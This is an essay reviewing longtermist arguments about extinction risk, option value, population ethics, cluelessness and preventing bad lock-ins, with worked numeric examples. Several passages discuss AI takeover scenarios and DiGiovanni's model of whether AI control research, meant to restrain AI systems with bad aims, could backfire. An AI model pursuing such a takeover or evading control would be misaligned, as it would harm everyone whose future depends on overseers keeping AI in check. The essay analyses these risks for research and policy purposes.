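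In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) ask whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it. They assume that most of what is at stake lies in space, where vastly more beings could live than on Earth. They therefore consider the option of not settling space, which is much less drastic than ending civilisation.

Future people might make this choice better than people today. They might have better values, since each generation tends to reject some of its ancestors' moral views. They would probably know more about what settling space would be like, and they might be more willing to act on moral reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this kind of option value is very unlikely to be negative, because people who stayed on Earth for altruistic reasons probably wouldn't do so in exactly the cases where settling space would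 have been good.

However, a little progress in each of these respects isn't enough. Future people who understood the case against settling space would also have to resist strong economic pressure to go and stop every group that wanted to leave. If they failed at any of these, humanity would settle space regardless, and leaving them the decision would have gained nothing.

### Why the option may be missing when people need it

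In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Oswald-Drummond replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future probably wouldn't use the option, because they would lack the ability to coordinate or wouldn't care enough to try. If they had both the ability and the will, their world would probably not have become so terrible. For example, an economy spread over a thousand planets might depend on the labour of suffering minds. The workers would want to stop it, but only the owners could, and they wouldn't want to.

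*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, credits the arguments for this reply to people at the Effective Altruism Foundation. Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes at length, wrote that nobody's main worry is a future run by careful, well-meaning thinkers. He expects most future suffering to come from scenarios in which things go wrong unexpectedly and compassionate people never gain control.

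Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the same conclusion and illustrate it with invented numbers. In their example, either indifferent or good actors will control the future. Careful reflection will support either the view that preventing suffering matters most or a balanced view that also values happiness, and good actors hold whichever view is right. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

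| Which moral view is right | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to go |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option. Good actors would use the option only in the top right case, which raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent actors also stayed on Earth whenever settling space would be bad, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. More than nine-tenths of the option's possible value is lost because indifferent actors don't use it.

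The remaining value depends heavily on whether bad futures can be reformed. In this example, each percentage point of probability that indifferent actors would change their minds in time adds about 0.26, so a chance of about 5% would make the average positive. Such reform has happened before, as when the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, although many powerful people profited from it. But the abolitionists could publish, petition and vote, and a regime that had locked in its values might allow none of these.

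Option value also depends on why someone is uncertain. A person who can't decide how much weight suffering deserves can hope that wiser descendants will work it out, but a person who fears that those descendants will be selfish gains little by leaving the decision to them. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option was worth 0.07. They consider this fairly modest, though they stress how uncertain it is.

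Gloor thinks option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Even a civilisation that had reflected carefully would still have some risk of severe suffering to reduce, and its members might make discoveries that changed how they thought about such risks. He criticises people who give only a 1% to 20% chance to moral views that greatly value happy lives, yet conclude from option value alone that preventing extinction must be a top priority.

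Other doubts apply even to futures that people control. A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post pointed out that a reflective human civilisation might still endorse harsh retribution, or accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous benefits. People could also lose the option early. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, notes that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate afterwards.

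None of this refutes option value in general. Another commenter asked Oswald-Drummond to change his title because it might make readers think otherwise. His argument works because the people who would need to use the option are the least likely to be able to. By contrast, two governments that sign a ten-year treaty instead of a permanent one will probably both still be there to renegotiate it.

### What might take humanity's place

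The option value argument leaves out the possibility of another civilisation taking humanity's place after extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers a disaster that kills all humans but spares most other mammals. Earth would remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a technological civilisation in that time. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%.

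If both figures are exactly 50%, the chance that neither happens, and that human extinction leaves no civilisation here, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. In the other 75% of cases, another civilisation would take humanity's place. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth only 25% of what it would be if nothing could replace humanity. This matches MacAskill's estimate that its value might be 75% lower.

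The reduction depends on how good the replacements would be. If a human future is worth V and a replacement would be worth k × V, extinction loses V − 0.75 × k × V.

| Value of a replacement civilisation | Long-run value lost through extinction |
|---|---|
| As good as a human one (k = 1) | 25% of V |
| Half as good (k = 0.5) | 62.5% of V |
| Neither good nor bad (k = 0) | 100% of V |
| As bad as a human one would be good (k = −1) | 175% of V |

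The probabilities also depend on the cause of extinction. A disaster that destroyed all life on Earth would leave only the aliens to replace humanity, so the reduction would be 50% even with equally good replacements. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably take humanity's place itself. A new species might also take so long to evolve that its civilisation could reach much less of space than humanity could, making it a smaller substitute.

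The chance that another civilisation would replace humanity matters even more to pessimists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people's considered values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so other civilisations would share fewer of them. Someone who expects a human future to be bad should then expect an alien one to be worse. Suppose a human future is worth −20 and a replacement would be worth −50. With a 75% chance of a replacement, extinction is worth −37.5, so this pessimist should still prefer that humanity survives. If the replacement were worth more than about −27, the pessimist should prefer extinction. Some early readers of the article thought their own considered values wouldn't depend on being human at all. If so, they have less reason to expect an alien future to be worse.

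A surviving humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings people would care about if they knew more. If it does, they suppose, people would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing the harm they found. They also guess that people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. From these guesses, they roughly calculate that humanity would prevent about twice as much harm as it deliberately caused. But if the ratio of altruistic to cruel spending were below 21 to 1, humanity would cause more harm than it prevented, and nobody has good evidence for any particular ratio.

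### Whether a human future would be good

It is unclear from the present whether the future would be good. Most people seem content with their lives, but the average factory-farmed animal probably has a life not worth living. There are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates for every human, and many small animals die painfully soon after birth. In one of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's models, spreading today's world through space is good if each being's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, but bad if it is proportional to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, and no experiment could show which rule is right.

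They are more confident in an argument about what future beings will want. Those beings might share our considered values or care about things that seem neutral to us, but they are very unlikely to want the exact opposite. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would not particularly dislike happy people. The best futures would therefore contain beings who worked hard to create value, while in most bad futures few beings would try to create misery for its own sake.

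This argument is more reassuring about malice than about indifference. Factory farming, for example, makes animals suffer as a side effect of producing food. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such side effects could be devastating, but suggest that deliberate efforts could create happiness far more efficiently than side effects create suffering. If future people spend 1% of their resources on creating happy minds and 99% on work done by minds that suffer, each unit spent on happiness must do at least 99 times as much good as each unit of work does harm to offset the suffering. Minds designed for happiness might achieve this, but nobody has built such a mind.

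Projects that reduce the risk of extinction can also do good in other ways. A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might be more hostile and less careful with dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-run benefit of preventing such lesser catastrophes is half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction itself. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, Rozendal (2019) likewise argues that reducing the sources of extinction risk could be worthwhile even if the future would be worse than extinction. These benefits vary by project. A treaty that calms relations between nuclear powers makes many dangers less likely, but a bunker that keeps a few thousand people alive does little for anyone else.

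People who agree about all these facts may still disagree about how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. Suppose a good future would contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a terrible one 200 units of suffering and no happiness. The table shows how heavily a person would have to weigh suffering, relative to happiness, before the future as a whole looked worse than nothing.

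| Chance of the terrible future | Weight on suffering at which the future breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 1.1 |

With a 10% chance of the terrible future, someone who counts a unit of suffering as twice as important as a unit of happiness still finds the future good on balance, but someone who counts it as five times as important does not. Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. No weight in the table is high enough to capture their view, and they would treat even a tiny chance of the terrible future as decisive.

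### Who counts, and how

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) reviews its main theories. Under total utilitarianism, extinction is an immense loss if future lives would be good on balance. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it would favour painlessly killing everyone, and most philosophers now reject it. Mogensen adds that even negative utilitarianism doesn't plainly favour human extinction, because animals would go on suffering without us.

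The procreation asymmetry is a more popular view. It holds that adding a miserable person to the world makes things worse, but adding a happy person makes things neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that this view doesn't imply that extinction would be better, even though some future people will be miserable and the happy ones don't count in favour of survival. In his example, the numbers measure how well each person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

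| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | – | – |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The second outcome adds two lives worth living, so by the asymmetry it isn't worse than the first. The third is plausibly better than the second, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. The third therefore can't be worse than the first, even though it adds a miserable life. Under the asymmetry, many good lives can cancel out some bad ones. But good lives can cancel out other benefits in the same way, so someone who accepts the asymmetry may have trouble showing that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life would be happy.

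The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence always harms a person, because the pain in a life counts against it while the pleasure is no advantage over never existing. Mogensen finds a similar flaw in this argument. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. But a life with great happiness and a little pain seems better than a life of only mild pleasure, so it can't be worse than never existing either.

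Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the value of future lives. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even if creating happy people has no value, a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the world's population at the time. This reason is just as strong if another species would later replace humanity. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses philosophers who think humanity's existence is also valuable for its own sake. Mogensen doubts that this supports survival as strongly as they claim, partly because humans have destroyed so many other things worth conserving.

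Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* discusses cautious decision theories that can favour extinction because it limits how bad the future can get. Without people, suffering on Earth would end when the brightening sun boils away the oceans, within one or two billion years, while humans could spread suffering much further. Pettigrew's argument draws on Lara Buchak's principle that choices affecting future people should be very cautious, because nobody knows how much risk those people would accept.

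Mogensen replies that being cautious on behalf of each person differs from being cautious about their total wellbeing. He describes a lottery with two policies for two cautious people. Judged by their own attitudes to risk, each would do better under the second policy. Yet the first policy gives them more total wellbeing whichever ticket comes up. Respect for individual caution therefore can't by itself justify the extra caution about humanity's total wellbeing that the argument for extinction requires.

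### What suffering-focused writers recommend

Writers who give special weight to suffering disagree about how much to invest in preventing extinction. Gloor, quoted by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, tentatively considers most such work other than AI alignment unpromising from this perspective, and thinks some of it might be harmful. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has mixed feelings about preventing extinction because of what might happen if humans settle space. David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, points out that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

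But people can doubt that preventing extinction should be a priority without wanting extinction to happen. Oswald-Drummond says he isn't suggesting that anyone consider increasing the risk of extinction. Pearce thinks there is no ethical use in contemplating the destruction of civilisation, and Tomasik advises people who care only about suffering to work on projects that more clearly reduce it. These include research on how AI systems could fail without causing terrible suffering, rules against threats between powerful AI systems, and efforts to extend moral concern to animals and digital minds.

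These projects also do better on the test for bad lock-ins, which is whether something less permanent would work as well. Suppose a good future is worth 100, an s-risk has a 10% chance and would be worth −1,000, and an empty world is worth 0. The open future is then worth −10, so extinction looks preferable. But lowering the chance of the s-risk from 10% to 8% raises the value of the open future to 12. This modest reduction makes survival better than extinction and keeps the good future possible.

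The Sentience Institute, which studies how people's moral concern expands, distinguishes risks to the number of future individuals from risks to the quality of their lives. People with different values can more easily jointly support work on quality. Hardly anyone wants a future full of suffering, so suffering-focused groups that do this work can find allies nearly everywhere. Most people also want humanity to survive, so groups that welcomed extinction would make enemies of almost everyone and discredit their own concern for suffering.

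Catastrophes are also a very unreliable way to prevent suffering. A war or a pandemic would itself cause suffering on a huge scale. Most such disasters would leave survivors, who might rebuild with more brutal values or race one another to develop dangerous technology. Even someone who thought the world would be better without people should therefore expect a catastrophe to make things worse.

### Rights, moral uncertainty and error

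Judging that one outcome is better than another doesn't make it permissible to bring about the better one. A doctor may be convinced that a patient's remaining years will contain more pain than pleasure, but she may not kill him against his will. Deliberately causing human extinction would violate the same right of more than eight billion people. Mogensen notes that what people ought to do may depend on more than the value of outcomes. The rights objection applies less to how a charity spends its budget, since a donor who funds work on s-risks instead of asteroid defence violates nobody's rights.

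Moral uncertainty can be another reason for restraint, depending on how good or bad the future would be on each moral view. Suppose someone has 70% confidence in a view on which humanity's future is worth −10, and 30% confidence in one on which it is worth 100. Weighted by confidence, the average is 23, so this person should want humanity to survive despite leaning towards pessimism. But if the future were worth −1,000 on the first view, the average would be −670. These averages also assume that value can be measured on the same scale across the two views, which is doubtful. Mogensen warns that the range of available theories may tilt such calculations towards pessimism.

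The risk of error is easier to assess. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people are trying to judge at least 500 million years of the future from about 10,000 years of civilisation and 200 years of industry. Anyone who tried this in the distant past would probably have got it wrong, perhaps because they ignored animals or didn't know there were other worlds to settle. Any confident verdict today could also be wrong.

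Errors are especially dangerous when one person can act for everybody. If 100 people independently consider whether humanity should continue, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it shouldn't, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will reach that conclusion. If each were willing to act alone, humanity's survival would depend on the judgement of whoever was most mistaken. A person who finds the argument for extinction convincing should therefore remember that many others have considered the same question and rejected it, and that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

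## Whether preventing lock-in is robustly good

In each case so far, preventing one lock-in risked allowing something worse. Many people who work against lock-in instead want to make all bad lock-ins less likely. That carries less risk, because it also makes many of the possible replacements less likely.

### One lock-in or all of them

Targeted prevention makes a particular lock-in less likely, as a treaty against world government would. General prevention makes many or all bad lock-ins less likely. Protecting free criticism is fairly general, because nearly anyone who wanted to rule forever would have to suppress it.

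Suppose several bad lock-ins are possible. One has probability p₁ and would be worth L₁, another has probability p₂ and would be worth L₂, and so on. If none of them happens, the future stays open and is worth V on average. Now suppose a measure cuts all these probabilities by the same fraction, c. The future then stays open in the cases where the measure prevents a lock-in, so the measure gains:

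c × [p₁ × (V − L₁) + p₂ × (V − L₂) + ...]

If V is greater than every L, every term in the brackets is positive and the measure does good, however the lock-ins compare with one another. A mild dictatorship may well block a cruel one, but the measure makes both less likely.

For example, suppose an open future is worth 100, a stagnant dictatorship 20 and a cruel tyranny −500. The table compares a general measure that cuts the risks of dictatorship and tyranny by a tenth each with a targeted measure that halves only the risk of dictatorship. The targeted measure raises the probabilities of the open future and the tyranny by the same proportion.

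| Chances of an open future, the dictatorship and the tyranny | Gain from the general measure | Gain from the targeted measure |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 13.6 | −7 |

In the more dangerous world, a future without the dictatorship has a one-in-four chance of ending in tyranny and is worth −50 on average. The dictatorship is better than that, so preventing it does harm. The general measure does more good in the dangerous world than in the safer one, because tyranny is more likely there.

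A measure does good if it lowers some risks and raises none, even if it doesn't lower them all by the same fraction. It may do harm if it lowers one risk but raises another, as when merging AI companies makes an AI takeover less likely but a dictatorship more likely. With the values above, moving one percentage point of probability from the dictatorship to an open future gains 0.8, while moving one point from an open future to the tyranny loses 6. A measure that adds one point to the risk of tyranny is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of dictatorship by more than 7.5 points.

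Most real measures fall between targeted and general. If every company had to publish its AI research, for instance, no group could keep a decisive invention to itself, which would make several kinds of dictatorship less likely. But a small and cruel group could also use the research. Supporters of such a rule can't rely on the algebra for general prevention just because the rule works against concentrated power.

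### What general prevention assumes

General prevention is still good only if an open future is better than the average lock-in it prevents. A pessimist can accept this, as with a single lock-in, but may also think extinction is better than an open future. Suppose an open future is worth −10, a dictatorship −50 and extinction 0, and each of these two lock-ins has a 10% chance. If a measure cuts both chances to 9% and makes an open future more likely instead, expected value rises by 0.4 from the lower chance of dictatorship and falls by 0.1 from the lower chance of extinction. The pessimist should support this measure, but should prefer one that reduces only the chance of dictatorship. People who disagree about the value of the future can therefore also disagree about how general prevention should be.

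V also has to include any lock-ins that happen after the measure stops working. If some lock-in is inevitable, prevention can only postpone it. If 70% of early lock-ins would be bad, and 70% of later ones would be equally bad, the delay gains only the years in between. Prevention has a large long-run benefit only if later lock-ins would be better than early ones. They might be, if the people who cause them have learned more and if the people trying to seize power early are unusually ruthless, but delay alone doesn't guarantee either.

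The future could also turn out terribly without anyone locking it in. Rival powers might carry out threats against each other, or somebody might invent a cheap and devastating weapon. Let q be the chance of such an outcome in an open future, and suppose the outcome is worth −500 and an open future without it is worth 100. In the safer world from the table, the average bad lock-in is worth −84, because a fifth of them are tyrannies. By the break-even formula, the general measure does good if q is below about 31%, compared with the earlier 13% for preventing the dictatorship alone.

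A terrible outcome that became permanent would be a lock-in even if nobody had chosen it, so a completely general measure against lock-in would have to prevent Bostrom's evolutionary loss as well as dictatorship. Probably no measure can cut both risks by the same fraction, because restraining competition may take a strong central authority. The algebra describes an ideal that real measures only approach, and it matters most when choosing between measures that are otherwise equally promising.

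### When nobody can estimate the values

So far V and L have been known numbers, but nobody can measure the value of civilisation in a million years. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, collects evidence on how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. Some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about thirty years ahead.

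In one case in the preprint, people know nothing about the distant future. They should then treat a good future and an equally bad one as equally likely, so V is zero. On that assumption, a proposed $250 billion programme against pandemics usually costs far more than $100 per year of life saved, the figure for some of the best global health charities. But if the future has a 50.1% chance of being mostly good instead of 50%, the programme is more cost-effective than the charities on four of the preprint's six estimates. The result therefore depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which no forecaster could detect.

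Preventing lock-in seems to avoid this difficulty because it can do good even if V is negative. *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes a 2021 passage in which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill make this point about AI lock-in. They argue that people who work on AI safety and policy are trying to improve a civilisation that will exist either way.

This is a good reply to pessimism but not to complete ignorance. People who know nothing about what an open future would contain probably also know nothing about what a dictatorship would contain after a million years. Both are then worth zero on average, and so is the difference. Supporters of prevention need a reason to think that an open future is better than a locked-in one. Such a reason is easier to find than a value for either future, just as a passenger can know that a sober driver is safer than a drunk one without knowing how many accidents either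 will have.

Sometimes, however, people have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. In 2016 Greaves called this "complex cluelessness" and distinguished it from a simpler kind. In an example of the simpler kind, someone leaves home a minute late and slightly changes the traffic, which may change when couples meet and which children they have. One of those children might become a tyrant, but leaving on time could have the same effect. The person has no reason to think either choice is more likely to produce a tyrant, so they can ignore the possibility.

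Someone deciding whether to publish a detailed study of how a dictator could seize power with AI faces complex cluelessness. The study might help legislators close gaps in the law, but it might also show a plotter what to do or persuade a frightened government to seize the technology first. These possibilities are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Some philosophers represent this kind of uncertainty with imprecise probabilities, using every probability the evidence allows instead of a single one. Suppose a treaty would lower the chance of the dictatorship worth 20 by ten percentage points. In most of the cases where the treaty prevented the dictatorship, the future would stay open and be worth 100, but in a fraction s of them the tyranny worth −500 would arise instead. The treaty's expected gain is 8 − 60 × s.

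| Share of prevented dictatorships that become tyrannies (s) | Expected gain from the treaty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 15% | −1 |
| 25% | −7 |

If the evidence allows probabilities from 5% to 25%, the expected gain runs from +5 to −7. Someone who picks 10% will support the treaty and someone who picks 15% will oppose it, though neither can show the other is mistaken. Maximality, a common rule for imprecise probabilities, counts one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, so under this rule the treaty is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

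That doesn't make the two options equal, because any small advantage would settle a choice between equal options. Suppose the treaty's supporters add a clause that gains exactly 1 whatever happens. The range now runs from −6 to +6, and the rule still can't rank the treaty against doing nothing. So a small consideration in favour of prevention can't settle the choice.

### The argument from unawareness

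DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the ranges are this wide for every attempt to improve the world as a whole. He uses "unawareness" to mean that people picture many possible futures only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all.

People picture some futures, such as AI takeover, too vaguely. An AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the resources. One person could think the paperclips four times as likely, another could think the reverse, and the evidence wouldn't show who was right. DiGiovanni doesn't think a more detailed list of futures would help enough, because each item would still cover many different worlds, and nobody could consider more than a few of the features that distinguish them.

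The futures people think of may also be a biased sample. People who like to act may think mostly of ways acting could succeed, and anxious people may think mostly of ways it could go wrong. DiGiovanni adds that people tend to hear about ideas that interest them or circulate among their friends. Nobody knows the direction of the overall bias.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates his argument in three premises. First, to be justified in preferring an action because of its consequences for everyone, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of himself, able to add up all those consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Second, he has no such reason if he understands the consequences too coarsely. Third, people understand the consequences of all their actions that coarsely. Together, the premises imply that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any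 other because it is better for the world as a whole.

He illustrates this with research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad aims. In his model, civilisation may lock in the values of AI systems that have taken over, of fairly benevolent people, or of fairly malevolent people. A fourth category covers all other outcomes. He gives ranges for the value of each outcome and for how much the research would change its probability. The table shows how changing one main assumption can turn a gain into a loss.

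| Assumption that changes | Expected gain if it is favourable | Expected gain if it is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent human rule is worth 2, or only 0.2, when AI rule is worth 0.7 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers the chance of AI takeover by half a percentage point, or raises it by as much | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Benevolent people gain all the probability that AI loses, or only a fifth of it | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

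The research could raise the chance of a takeover by making companies complacent or by speeding up AI development. DiGiovanni says he made up the figures, and he considers this part of his point, since nobody else has better ones. But because the figures are made up, the model can show only that wide ranges produce an unclear answer. He and his critics disagree about whether the ranges should be so wide.

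DiGiovanni argues that altruists wrongly consider some strategies robust, including a focus on near-term lock-in. He thinks this one is among the strongest in theory. If a lock-in may happen soon, people can hope to foresee how their actions will affect it, and if it lasts, they can hope to judge whether the effect is good. But he denies that they can do either well enough.

On one view, a strategy for influencing a lock-in needs outcome robustness, meaning that changing the chance of the lock-in in the intended direction would do good. This is hard to establish because people picture both a future run by AI and one run by benevolent humans too vaguely to compare them. They know even less about what other civilisations might exist elsewhere and how either future would affect those civilisations. The strategy also needs implementation robustness, meaning that it has the intended effect on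 the lock-in and no side effects that outweigh it. This is hard to establish too, because nobody has experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent system, and an attempt to prevent one lock-in can make others more likely.

DiGiovanni shows that the strategy can fail even under favourable assumptions. Suppose everyone agrees that benevolent rule is better than AI rule, which is better than malevolent rule. An intervention moves ten percentage points of probability from AI rule to benevolent rule, and only one point from AI rule to malevolent rule. If benevolent rule is 50 units better than AI rule and malevolent rule is 100 units worse, the intervention gains 4 units in expectation. If benevolent rule is only 5 units better, it loses 0.5. The intervention does harm whenever the gap between AI rule and malevolent rule is more than ten times the gap between AI rule and benevolent rule.

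Some people would work against lock-in anyway, reasoning that if they can't affect the long run, they have nothing to lose by trying. DiGiovanni rejects this because his claim is that people are too unaware to say whether, on balance, they are avoiding locking in something worse, not that the future is too chaotic for anyone to influence. This is a much stronger form of Oswald-Drummond's "minor point", which relied on a lock-in that blocked something worse. DiGiovanni says that nobody can rule this out for any lock-in.

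### Replies to the argument

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable probabilities vary so widely. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. He answers that this greatly understates how often such work could backfire. Greaves and MacAskill are right that an altruist needn't take every imaginable probability seriously, but they need evidence to exclude the unfavorable ones. In the treaty example, they would need evidence that fewer than about 13% of the prevented dictatorships would have become tyrannies. Without it, saying that the range stops above zero only repeats their side of the disagreement.

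MacAskill has also argued that unforeseeable harms and benefits cancel out, so people can act on the effects they can estimate. This is plausible for a choice like leaving home a minute late. With lock-in, however, people already know of some reasons to expect harm and others to expect benefit, and DiGiovanni points out that each new discovery should change what they expect of the possibilities they haven't yet discovered. Somebody who learns that safety research can speed up AI development has some reason to suspect other unwelcome side effects, but it is unclear how strongly they should suspect them.

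Another objection is that ordinary decisions also have consequences that nobody has thought of, yet people can still choose a doctor sensibly. DiGiovanni replies that people understand roughly how medicine works and have seen doctors succeed before. By this standard, work on the early, familiar stages of a lock-in has better implementation robustness than work on the later ones. People have long experience of coups, rigged elections and captured courts, so they know something about how to make a seizure of power less likely, but they have no experience of a constitution that an AGI enforces for a million years. Focusing on the early stages still leaves the comparison between the distant futures as uncertain as before.

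A competition in August 2026 invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 entries and that the judges' views had not changed significantly. The judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the outcome is only weak evidence that the argument withstood the objections.

Elliott Thornley won first place by arguing that even people with very imprecise probabilities can rule some actions out. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether AI takeover or dictatorship is the greater danger, and considers any probability from 1% to 99% reasonable. Work against the greater danger gains 10, work against the other gains nothing, and a third project gains 1 for certain. Neither kind of work has a higher expected gain than the third project on every reasonable probability. But tossing a coin to choose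 between them has an expected gain of 5 whatever the probability, so choosing the third project is a mistake.

Thornley's argument is clever but is little help with lock-in prevention. It eliminates only actions that are not best on any reasonable probability. In the treaty example, signing is best if preventing a dictatorship leads to a tyranny 5% of the time, and doing nothing is best if it does so 25% of the time, so the argument eliminates neither. Jesse Clifton, another judge, raised the related doubt that an action may be best on one reasonable probability and terrible on another.

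Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the all-or-nothing rule with degrees of justification. In one of his formulas, as the judges describe it, an option's score is the midpoint of its range minus the midpoint of the alternative's range, divided by the sum of the two ranges' half-widths. The treaty's range of −7 to +5 has a midpoint of −1 and a half-width of 6. Doing nothing is worth exactly 0, so the treaty scores −1/6, which counts weakly against it. A measure with a range of −1 to +9 would score 4/5, which is strong support even though its worst case is slightly harmful. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists two other essays whose titles also criticize the all-or-nothing rule.

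This is the most useful of the winning ideas for lock-in prevention, because it favours measures with small, well-understood downsides over ambitious ones that might backfire badly. Its weakness, as Clifton noted, is that nobody knows exactly where the ranges end. If the lower end of the second measure's range moved from −1 to −11, its midpoint would fall from 4 to −1 and the conclusion would reverse. The method therefore works only if people have some evidence about the worst case.

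The other second-place essay, by an entrant using the name Impartial Partially, defended a form of "bracketing". People who use this method set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the essay's version, they ask whether an action is better or worse for each individual and ignore the individuals for whom they can't tell. The far future then has little bearing on the decision, because nobody can say who will live then or how an action will affect them.

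Bracketing gives a clear reason to stop a dictator who would imprison or kill people now alive. But it gives the same kind of reason to accept a bad lock-in that spares living people a war, as Bosnia's settlement may have done. It gives a reason to prevent the early harms of a lock-in, but no reason for or against its permanence, which was the original concern. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni doubts the best versions of bracketing would give much practical guidance.

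*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know all the relevant facts but not yet have worked out what they imply. In West's model, people can estimate how much they are still missing and reduce it by deliberating for longer. The model fits some questions about lock-in, such as whether a draft treaty has a loophole, which careful readers could find within weeks. It fits less well where the facts don't exist yet, as with the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built. The lock-in may also happen while people are still deliberating.

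Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument is not a reason to accept a bad lock-in. Someone who accepts a dictatorship because it might block a worse tyranny also has to compare distant futures, and is just as unaware of them. DiGiovanni stresses that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who can't judge the total consequences. Those values count heavily against helping a dictator to power. They are less help in deciding, for example, whether an agreement about distant galaxies should last for fifty years or forever.

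Preventing lock-in is therefore robust to disagreement about how good the future will be, as the commenter under Oswald-Drummond's post claimed, but not to ignorance about what would replace the lock-in. General measures require less knowledge of the replacement than targeted ones, because they also make many of the worst replacements less likely, but they still require some. A commenter under DiGiovanni's post doubted that the possible harms of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the obvious benefits. That is a reasonable judgement about general measures, but it rests on intuition, and DiGiovanni would reply that intuition is least reliable on this scale.

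### Questions for a proposed intervention

An evaluator who can't estimate the value of the whole future can still examine a particular proposal. Suppose several governments are considering a fifty-year ban on sending settlers or self-replicating machines to other stars. The evaluator should start by asking precisely which lock-in the ban would prevent. Most directly, it would prevent whoever launches first from owning distant star systems forever. Its supporters might say that it also prevents tyranny, war and the waste of resources, but each of those dangers might need a different remedy, so the evaluator should consider them separately.

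The evaluator should then ask what is likely to happen instead. The governments might use the fifty years to agree on a fair division, or one of them might cheat and take nearly everything. Suppose a scramble among several countries would be worth 60, an agreed division 90, and one government taking nearly everything 10. The ban is worthwhile if the chance of successful cheating is below 37.5%. If the evidence is consistent with any chance from 10% to 60%, the ban's expected gain ranges from −18 to +22, and the evaluator can't recommend it on these grounds.

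The governments could improve the proposal by adding inspectors at every large launch site. If this reduced the chance of successful cheating to between 10% and 30%, the gain would be between 6 and 22, and the ban would be the better choice at every probability in that range. DiGiovanni would object that the evaluator may have missed other outcomes. But the calculation shows which of the known uncertainties mattered most and how to reduce it.

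It also matters whether people could reverse the replacement more easily than the original lock-in. A worse outcome can be preferable if it is likely to end. Suppose that preventing a permanent dictatorship worth 20 leads to a military government that would be worth −50 if it lasted. If that government has a 60% chance of falling and giving way to an open future worth 100, the expected value is 40, twice that of the dictatorship. If everyone obeys the space ban, governments can lift it at any time, but if somebody cheats, nobody could recall the machines.

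Finally, the evaluator should ask whether a narrower measure would be enough. Governments could allow exploration but refuse to recognise any claim to another star system for fifty years, much as the Antarctic Treaty barred new claims without keeping anyone out. That would interfere less with science and need fewer inspectors. It would be enough if legal title decided who kept a star system, but governments would need the wider ban if whoever arrived first could hold it by force.
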